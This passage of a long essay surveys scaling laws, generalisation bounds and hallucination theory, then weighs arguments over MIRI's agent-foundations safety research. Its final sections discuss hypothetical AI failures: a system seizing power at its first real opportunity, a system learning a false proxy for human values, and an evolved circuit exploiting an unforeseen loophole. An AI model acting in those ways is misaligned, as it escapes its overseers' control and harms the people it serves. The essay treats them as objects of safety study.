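| Gopher, 2022 constants | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, refitted | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The split is best when 1% more parameters and 1% more data lower the loss equally, that is, when α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the 2022 constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so by its makers' own formula it should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues found that those constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20. With the refitted constants, both products are about 0.028, and the formula agrees with the first two methods. The new value of B is still uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293.

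Developers now often depart from the optimal split on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. For those numbers the refitted formula gives a loss of 2.02, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.97 for a fifth more training compute, but producing each token takes only about a ninth of the computation. (The example stretches the formula well beyond the data behind it, and Meta used different text.)

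Forecasts of loss became routine. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### What a bound and a fitted law each answer

Classical theory contributed the form of the 2022 formula. Hoffmann and colleagues derive it by splitting the loss much as Bottou and Bousquet had split the excess error. They also cite theoretical reasons to expect an exponent of about ½ for both the size and data terms. The measured exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, so a developer still needed the 400 training runs to find them.

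The exponents in the OpenAI laws are smaller still, partly because those laws have no floor. In the refitted formula, going from one billion to ten billion tokens cuts the data term by 57%, but the total loss, which includes the floor, falls only from 2.88 to 2.28, even when model size doesn't limit it. A power law without a floor would need an exponent of about 0.10 to match that drop, close to the 0.095 in the 2020 OpenAI laws.

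These slow rates do not contradict the theorems of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Their inequality limits the generalisation gap for a fixed hypothesis class, whereas Hestness and colleagues enlarged the model along with the data. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, as the 2022 advice recommends, a bound based on the ratio of VC dimension to examples never improves, yet the loss still falls. Large language models also see most of their training text only once, so the loss on each new batch is an unbiased estimate of test loss, and there is almost no gap to bound. The 1971 inequality does not predict how low the training loss will go, so builders have to measure it.

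Unlike a PAC bound, a scaling law predicts performance accurately enough to plan a budget, but it holds only for the same kind of text, network and training recipe, and only if the trend continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model, because slopes can differ between ranges of experiments. The 2020 law, for example, fitted its own data well but for two years encouraged developers to build models that were too large for their training text.

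### Attempts to derive the exponents

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, as simple regularities that people measured before anyone could derive them. Kaplan and colleagues had already hoped for a theory that would explain their scaling laws as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a model with N parameters divides it into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. A straight-line fit within a patch misses a smooth target by about the square of the width, and squaring that error gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then correspond to about 53 dimensions. The argument explains why exponents are small for complicated data, but predicting one requires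 a separate measurement of d, which is difficult for text.

In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues worked out when the classical rate should appear. If the model's size stays fixed and the data grow without limit, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The slow exponents appear when the data grow and the model is already so large that only the amount of data limits performance, or when the model grows and data are already so plentiful that only the model's size does.

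Eric Michaud and colleagues started instead from the idea that a language model learns many separate facts and skills, some needed far more often than others. They assumed that the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α).

1. A model that has learned the n most common skills still lacks all the rarer ones, and their total frequency is proportional to n^(−α).
2. If n is proportional to the number of parameters, the loss falls like N^(−α).
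3. Learning the n-th skill takes a fixed number of occurrences in the data, so n grows like D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls like D^(−α/(1+α)).

Hoffmann and colleagues published a size exponent of α = 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the 0.28 they reported. The refitted constants agree less well. Their size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the new fit gives 0.366. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises a further doubt about explanations of this type, because it finds that the loss follows a power law in models trained on random walks on graphs, even though the data contain no obvious power law.

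The first prediction of an exponent from real text came in 2026. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, compare a signal with sampling noise, as Cagnetta had earlier done for the random hierarchy model. Two tokens that stand n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens like n^(−β). In a text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore only make use of context up to a distance of about

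n* = P^(1/(2β))

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks like n^(−γ). Putting in n* gives

loss − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For instance, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundred times more text would let the model use ten times more context and halve its excess loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. With β measured from the same texts, the formula closely matched the learning curves of two kinds of transformer.

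This theory has no constants to adjust, but estimating γ requires at least one well-trained language model, because counting words cannot give reliable frequencies for long contexts. It covers only the limits set by the amount of data, not those set by model size, and both collections are tiny by commercial standards. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns everything within its usable context, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. By then, developers had been using fitted exponents to plan their training runs for about six years.

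### Loss and what a model can do

Customers care about how well a model performs tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Suppose a task requires getting ten tokens right. If the model gets each token right 70% of the time, it completes the task in 3% of attempts. Raising the per-token accuracy to 90% and then to 97% improves the loss only modestly at each step, but it raises the completion rate to 35% and then to 74%.

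Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow a predictable curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported good forecasts, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were erratic, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over part or all of the range. The results also depended on details of the set-up. On a test of conversational questions, one training collection seemed better than another when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one project and an irregular one in another.

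Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects and think better methods may improve the forecasts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports an encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have matching abilities when their losses match, even if their size and architecture differ. A developer who keeps the data fixed could forecast the loss from the compute and the ability from the loss. But developers often change their data, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable forecasts of task performance as an open challenge.

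Scaling laws for pretraining loss also leave out the compute that developers spend after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so a power law is the wrong shape. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves in experiments that took more than 400,000 processor-hours, and successfully forecast the performance of a run of 100,000 processor-hours. But training recipes differed both in how fast performance improved and in the ceiling it approached, so a curve fitted to one recipe does not apply to another.

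Developers can also let a finished model try a problem many times. If it solves each problem on 5% of attempts, 50 attempts per problem will solve about 92% of them. If it solves half of the problems on 10% of attempts and the rest never, its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts per problem will solve just under 50% of them. The average score is therefore not enough to predict the benefit of more attempts. Somebody also has to recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

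Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher illustrates how much about a model's performance a loss forecast does not predict. Chinchilla's loss was about 1% lower by the refitted formula. Its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher, already above the 63.4% that professional-level forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. Yet it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it answered 43.6% of questions truthfully, against 29.5% for Gopher, although earlier research had suggested that better imitation of text would not make models more truthful. Hoffmann and colleagues also had each model write 25,000 passages without a prompt, and the average toxicity scores were almost the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

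## 2017–2026: What survives of classical learning theory

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss but guarantee nothing. Classical theory can still provide guarantees for large networks if it stops treating every function in the hypothesis class alike. The finite-class calculation gives each function an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. Suppose instead that each function h gets a share P(h)·δ, where the builder fixes the weights P(h) before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1. The union bound still works, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

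true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The weights P(h) can come from a binary code in which no description is the beginning of another. A function that takes K bits to describe can then have the weight 2^(−K), and ln(1/P(h)) becomes K ln 2, as in the formula that Goldblum and colleagues used. A network that fits its training data therefore cannot overfit much if it compresses to far fewer bits than there are training examples.

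This bound passes the test of random labels. A list of 55,000 random yes-or-no labels contains 55,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces it generally needs a description at least that long. The added term is then about 59 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee of doing better than guessing, which is wrong half the time.

### Bounds for image networks

In 1999 David McAllester proved a related theorem, the PAC-Bayes bound, for networks with random noise in their weights. Let P be a distribution over weights that the builder fixes in advance, and Q the distribution of the noisy weights after training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

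KL(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For two error rates q and p, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). On the right-hand side, it measures how much information training has put into the weights. Suppose P is a bell curve of width 1 for a single weight. That weight adds 4.1 to KL(Q‖P) if the network works only when the weight is within about 0.01 of the curve's centre, but nothing if the network works equally well when the weight varies over the curve's full width. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small KL(Q‖P) if it still works when most of them are noisy.

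John Langford and Rich Caruana computed such bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy extended the method to networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the random starting weights, then used gradient descent to find the Q with the lowest bound. For a network with 471,000 parameters, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, which gives an upper bound of 16.1% on the error. For the largest network, the bound was 22.3%. On random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous. A bound computed from held-out images would have been about 3%.

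Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used the compression methods that engineers use to fit networks on phones. They deleted two thirds of a small network's weights and rounded the rest to a few values. After an allowance for the weights' tolerance to noise, the network took 350 kilobytes, or about 2.9 million bits. That is a quarter of the 12 million bits in ImageNet's labels, but it was only just small enough for a non-vacuous bound. The method could not give a non-vacuous bound for AlexNet. They write that such bounds are useful for showing which properties matter for generalisation, and that held-out data give a better estimate of the error.

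Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained networks in compressed form from the start. They wrote the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Aw

where a random seed generates the starting point θ₀ and the matrix A, so only the short list w needs many bits. A digit network took 0.38 kilobytes this way, compared with 6.23 for Zhou and colleagues. The table gives the main results.

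| Source | Task | Ceiling on error | Guessing | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two groups of digits | 16.1% | 50% | Network with noisy weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST, ten digits | 46% | 90% | Pruned network with noisy weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 96.5% | 99.9% | Pruned network with noisy weights |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST, ten digits | 11.6% | 90% | Network trained in compressed form |
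| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% | Network trained in compressed form |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% | Network trained in compressed form |

None of these bounds applies to the network a builder would normally use, but they do explain some differences between networks. Convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones of the same size on ordinary pictures, but worse after Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, and their accuracy on new pictures changed in the same way. However, the bounds favoured smaller networks, even though larger ones usually generalise better.

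Much lower figures appear in the same literature, including 16.6% for CIFAR-10. Researchers get them by training a network on part of the data, centring P on the result, and computing the bound from the rest. Lotfi and colleagues found that almost all the learning then happens before the bound applies, so the bound amounts to a test on held-out pictures. The relevant figure for explaining why networks generalise is therefore 58.2%.

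### Bounds for language models

Text causes two further problems. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the loss −log₂ p has no upper limit, because the probability p that a model gives the right token can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples and capped the loss by mixing a small share of uniform random guessing into the model's predictions. With 10% guessing and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss on a token can't exceed 19 bits.

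The first non-vacuous bound for a language model guaranteed that a compressed GPT-2 with 124 million parameters would have an average loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. But compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. An ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is useless because it is higher than the loss from guessing.

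*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents. It used Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each step of a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, much milder compression was enough. At two bits for each of its 70 billion weights, Meta's LLaMA2-70B has about one bit for every nine tokens. If the loss can vary by 18 bits, the added term is roughly 3.6 bits. LLaMA2-70B still writes good text with its weights rounded this coarsely.

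In exchange, the guarantee is narrower. It limits the average loss if the next token after each context in the dataset were redrawn, so it doesn't cover contexts outside the dataset, such as a user's new question. It also concerns next-token prediction, not usefulness, and the chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds than the originals.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Marc Finzi and colleagues applied a refined generalization bound to models trained at the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to tokens. That ratio is the same for every model, so any improvement in the bound has to come from something else. The larger models' losses varied less from token to token, and their weights tolerated coarser rounding. When the bound accounts for both, the maximum generalization gap it allows shrinks as models grow.

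### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, who worked on the bounds of Lotfi and Finzi, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it never did. His main example is a polynomial with many powers of x, trained to minimise

error on the data + Σ γ^j wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers carry a larger penalty. If the data lie on a straight line, the method picks a straight line. If they are noise, it uses the high powers to fit the noise. It can therefore fit anything and still generalise when the data are simple. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit such as allowing only quadratics. He also reports that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

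The historical part of this argument is strong. Blumer and colleagues published a bound based on description length in 1987, and McAllester's theorem preceded AlexNet by 13 years. Anyone who concluded from VC theory that large networks must overfit was ignoring other results in the same field. But nobody computed a non-vacuous bound for a network of realistic size until five years after AlexNet, so builders had no reason from these results to expect AlexNet to succeed.

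Wilson also disputes the importance of gradient descent's implicit bias. He cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that it could generalise about as well as a trained one. This suggests that good solutions take up more of the space of weights than bad ones. Neyshabur and colleagues had supposed the opposite in 2014. Guessing weights is feasible only for small problems, so the question remains open for large networks.

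Wilson's claim that the bounds are also a guide to building models is weaker. His advice is to combine a flexible class of models with a preference for short descriptions. But researchers compute a bound from the training error and compressed size of a network they have already trained, by any method. The result is a guarantee for that network and does not show which architecture or optimiser would have produced a better one. Wilson himself says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and he lists feature learning among the things that do set neural networks apart. The clearest case of design advice from these bounds is sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues derived from a PAC-Bayes bound, though it may not work for the reason they gave.

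### Held-out test sets

The most widely used guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a function that the builder fixed before looking at the test examples. It requires no theory of networks and applies to the network that the builder will actually use, whatever its size. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the two-sided version gives a margin of ±1.4 percentage points.

Researchers break the condition when they use the same test set for years. Reuse does little harm if they choose all the networks in advance, because the union bound then raises the margin only to 2.3 points for 1,000 networks and 3.0 for a million. But researchers build on whatever scored well before. If the design of each of 1,000 successive networks depends on which earlier ones set a record, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and the margin is 19 points. In theory, much of the progress on a popular benchmark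 could be overfitting to its test set.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether reusing test sets had inflated reported accuracy in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues suggest instead that the new pictures were slightly harder.

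The results fit those of Yadav and Bottou on MNIST, where reusing the test set also did little damage. But they show that the guarantee holds only for pictures from the original source. When careful researchers tried to reproduce that source, the difference was several times larger than the guaranteed margin.

Moritz Hardt, Recht's co-author on the textbook, takes this as the starting point for *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that the classical theory of test sets cannot explain why benchmarks have worked so well, and that a benchmark's ranking of models is more reliable than its scores. On this view, researchers should study when a ranking holds on new data. Engineers had by then relied on shared test sets for decades, so a theory of benchmark rankings would also come after the practice.

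### Why language models state falsehoods

Learning theory has also provided an explanation for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. They connect writing a correct answer to the easier task of recognising one. Take a question with a set V of valid answers and a larger set E of plausible errors. Build a quiz in which half the items are true answers and half are random errors from E, and use the model as the judge, so that it accepts any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

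share of false answers the model writes ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − c

where c measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities for the accepted answers differ from the real frequencies. The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. The model gives each false answer that it accepts a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all the errors in E, it writes one of these at least a tenth of the time.
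2. If the judge rejects true answers, a calibrated model must still give the rejected answers about as much total probability as true answers have among them. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

When a model is asked for the birthday of someone the training data never mention, one answer is valid and 364 are wrong. The judge can do no better than chance, so its error rate is 50% and a calibrated model is wrong at least 99.7% of the time, which is also the error rate of guessing a date at random.

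An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), linked the hallucination rate to the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. That share is a classical estimate of how often the next fact encountered will be one the data did not contain. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

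The "must" in that title assumes that the model is calibrated. A model that answers only the questions whose answers it has memorised, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. The argument from rare facts also does not cover mistakes about things that are repeated often in the training data or stated in the user's question. Predicting a particular model's rate from the inequality requires measuring how often that model fails the quiz.

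Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes abstains. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 75%, the deduction is three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. This removes the incentive to guess when confidence is below the threshold, but it requires models that can judge their own confidence. Developers may also hesitate to adopt it if customers prefer a model that always answers.

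## The argument from this history against early safety theory

Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant proved their main theorems decades before anyone trained a network on a million photographs. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed to work even further ahead, on a theory of AI systems smarter than people. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls such a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought that no amount of testing could by itself justify enough confidence in such a system, because it might find plans that its programmers had never imagined. They argued that its builders would also have to understand exactly what problem it should solve and why its particular design would solve it. Nobody could study why a design would work until there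 was one, but they believed that work on understanding the problem could start at once.

Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which the machine follows every line of play to its end and works backwards. No computer can complete that search, but practical programs approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein argued that it is hard to trust a shortcut without knowing what it approximates. They acknowledged that application had come before theory in many fields, but wrote that "it is crucial that the theory come first" where mistakes can kill people.

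One of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems is how an agent, a system that acts to reach goals, should choose its actions. It must predict what would happen if it took each possible action, although a deterministic program will take only one of them. Suppose two exact copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A program that treats its copy's choice as fixed will refuse, since refusing scores higher whatever the copy does, and both copies end up with 1. But the copies always choose alike, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general rule that accounts for such links, and asked how it should treat a second program that behaves the same way only 98% of the time.

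This problem does not depend on how anyone builds the program. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein explain that they chose formal foundations because so little was known about the design of future systems. The agenda had a different title until 2016, when MIRI needed to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI's *New paper* (2016) says its researchers planned to divide their time about equally between the two.

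### Deconfusion

MIRI's *2018 Update*, published under Soares's name, describes the purpose of this research as deconfusion, meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not reason coherently about why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, but a student today can, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor worked out the concepts. MIRI's best-known result of this kind was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction and were not supposed to. He was excited because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

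By then MIRI was also writing software to test its ideas and looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, and it had decided to keep most of its new results private. In early 2024 MIRI said that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made public communication and policy its top priority (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024), although it still supported some alignment research at the end of that year (MIRI, 2024). MIRI explained the change by a lack of time, and it was as pessimistic about engineers' alignment work as about its own, although critics sometimes treat the change as an admission that agent foundations failed.

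### The argument from precedent

The case against agent foundations from the history of learning theory has five steps:

1. Learning theory was mature before deep learning succeeded.
2. It gave the builders of deep networks little guidance.
3. It did so because theorists wrote it before the technology existed.
4. Agent foundations is in the same position with respect to advanced AI.
5. Agent foundations will therefore not guide the safety of real systems.

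The safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a related case in a series of posts in 2022. They described deep learning as mostly engineering, in which people tinker first and explain later. In the 1980s many researchers had treated computer vision as applied mathematics, which Hendrycks and Woodside compared to starting work on a mail-delivery robot by studying differential geometry. They also pointed out that methods quickly become obsolete, so someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still applied in 2022, but could have built lasting datasets or brought more people into the field.

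In the comments on one post, Woodside thought it unlikely that usable theory would emerge for making deep learning safe, because mathematical approaches to making it more capable had largely not worked. Morgan Rogers replied that theory had shaped machine learning for decades, until learned systems overtook it by performing better. Rogers took this to mean that theoretical approaches to safety may require developers to accept less capable systems, much as privacy rules require them to give up useful data. Such a trade has a precedent in support vector machines, which came with a training guarantee. Anyone who insisted on that guarantee after 2012 would have had worse image classifiers.

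Rogers also claimed that theorists had identified failures before they appeared in real systems, and that people regularly work out attacks on image classifiers in theory first. The history only partly supports this, because Goodfellow and colleagues derived their attack after experiments had revealed adversarial examples.

Woodside's argument does not depend on the third step. He suggested that deep learning is not amenable to mathematical proof, which would hinder theorists whenever they worked. Theorists should do better now that they have large networks to study if they failed because they started too early, but they will keep failing if the cause lies in deep learning itself. The mathematics that engineers now use to set starting weights and learning rates is evidence against the strong form of Woodside's view, though little of it concerns how a trained network will behave.

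### Was timing the cause?

The first two steps are roughly right, with exceptions such as boosting. The third is much weaker. Baum and Haussler calculated their sample sizes for networks that people were already training, and Vapnik worked in the same department as LeCun. Five years after AlexNet, theorists who could measure large networks were still publishing vacuous bounds. Yet physicists had derived double descent two decades before AlexNet, and Schapire's proof about weak learners came before any boosting program. Timing alone therefore cannot explain why some theories succeeded and others failed.

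The demand for worst-case guarantees explains more of the theory's failure. Worst-case bounds were useless for large networks, while physicists' average-case calculations gave the right shape for the test-error curve. Boosting is an exception, since it succeeded with a proof that depends on a worst-case assumption, but its builder controls the whole procedure. A network's test error also depends on natural data, which nobody could describe mathematically.

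This diagnosis supports the case for agent foundations less than it seems to. Theorists can drop the worst case when they want to predict average accuracy, but safety theorists may not be able to, because an opponent, or a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, may search for an input on which a safeguard fails. If worst-case demands made learning theory uninformative, they could do the same to a safety theory that needs them, even one written after the systems exist.

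### What the theory would have to deliver

How far agent foundations resembles learning theory depends on what its supporters expect from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments for the research:

- Incidental utility: it helps somewhat, for instance by showing how flawed decision rules could make an AI fail.
- Deconfusion: people cannot align AI while their basic concepts are muddled, and clearer concepts would help even without an exact theory.
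- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory exact enough to build a safe agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including an opaque neural network.

The precise specification argument requires that people can understand and predict how at least one advanced system will act, while the prediction argument requires this for all advanced systems. The prediction argument is the most vulnerable to the precedent of statistical learning theory, since a VC bound also had to hold for every function in its class. But Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument. Its main supporter was John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics.

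The closest precedent for precise specification is the support vector machine, which its designers could justify from theory but which other people's neural networks later outperformed. Rice and Manheim report a similar worry from Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, as work close to MIRI's that did not seem applicable to real systems. He also thought that such descriptions might be too resource-intensive to use in practical systems. Others doubt that an exact theory exists. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy.

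Deconfusion is harder to judge by this history, because it is not meant to produce a bound or a design. MIRI compares it to probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning but does not enable anyone to sort pictures of cats. An engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about probability. In the terms used for learning theory, MIRI was offering vocabulary and some explanation. Learning theory did fairly well at vocabulary, since AlexNet's makers used its concepts to choose their safeguards. But having clear concepts did not prevent Geman and colleagues from adding a false assumption and making a mistaken forecast about what neural networks could not do.

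Progress in early safety theory is also hard to check. Zhang and colleagues could show with one set of experiments that a family of bounds explained nothing. MIRI admitted in 2018 that, for the time being, outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection, summarised by Rice and Manheim, that an imprecise theory can support conclusions one step away but not the longer chain of steps from ideas about rationality to a working AI system. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued that work on machine learning also clears up confusion about minds and agents, so agent foundations may not be the best way to do it.

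### Trial and error

Woodside accepted that if repeated engineering can never make AI safe, people should work on theory despite its poor record, but he did not believe that engineering would fail. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make AI safe by the same trial and error that made it capable.

MIRI had never claimed that developers need theory to make AI capable. Its 2018 statement pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without any model of what it was doing, and that AI developers might reach general intelligence in a similar way. This precedent worried MIRI because evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use birth control. On this view, deep learning's success without much theory is part of the danger and gives no reason to expect that safety can also do without theory.

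Soares developed the point in 2023 in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He wrote that early AI researchers had tried to understand minds, whereas modern engineers train enormous networks without that ambition. He thought the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI were dim without a science of artificial minds, and expected three obstacles even with one:

1. Whatever helps people understand an AI well enough to direct it will also help them make it more capable, and probably sooner.
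2. Until the science matures, regulators will not be able to tell real solutions from false ones.
3. The theory will have to work the first time an AI has a real opportunity to take power.

The history of deep learning gives some support to the first obstacle, since most of the theory that changed practice made training faster or more stable. Soares illustrates the third by imagining that people test a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well while his neighbours can still remove him, but that reveals little about what he will do with an army. Trial and error has the same weakness, because people may not be able to repeat the test that matters.

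But Soares's third obstacle applies to theories as well. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for everything people could then measure, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Soares thought researchers were far from a theory of minds that fitted even the laboratory data, and he recommended that humanity stop and look for another route. His argument is a reason to want a theory beforehand, but it doesn't suggest that one will arrive in time or work when it does.

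A critic in the comments answered with the example of the Wright brothers. They began with the published aerodynamic data, found much of it wrong, and collected their own by experiment. They could solve steering only once their gliders flew well enough. If AI resembles aircraft in this respect, researchers cannot complete the theory of control before they have capable systems to control. But the comparison leaves out the reason for Soares's pessimism, since other people could still try again after a glider crash.

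Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took a position between the two sides in 2022. He distinguished an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. He had started out mostly on the engineering side, but machine-learning systems had repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew. He concluded that anyone who takes past experience seriously should expect future failures that no present system shows, and that some might appear too quickly for engineers to wait for them. He also thought that philosophers underrate experiments, because findings on current systems often carry over surprisingly well to later ones. The poor record of generalisation bounds is weak evidence about the value of such thought experiments, because they are not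 theorems.

### Warnings

If the main reason to develop theory early is that some failures must not happen even once, then theory's record of warning about failures matters more than its record of guiding design. The history of warnings counts against theorists, because no theorem predicted adversarial examples and computer-security researchers came closer to predicting them.

An example in the 2014 agenda suggests why this might happen again. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a program was supposed to evolve a circuit that worked as an oscillator. Instead, it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They note that the program would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. They use this as a reason not to rely on tests, but a mathematical model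 also contains only the features that its author thought relevant.

The agenda also included questions that classical learning theory had left out. Suppose an AI learns what people value from examples in which happy people are labeled "good" and suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits the examples may be that people value human-shaped objects that imitate happiness, and the AI might then make such objects. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked how a system could notice what its training examples give no information about, and consult its operators on those points. PAC guarantees do not address this problem. The agenda was a better guide than classical theory to what might go wrong, but it did not solve the problem.

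### How much one precedent can show

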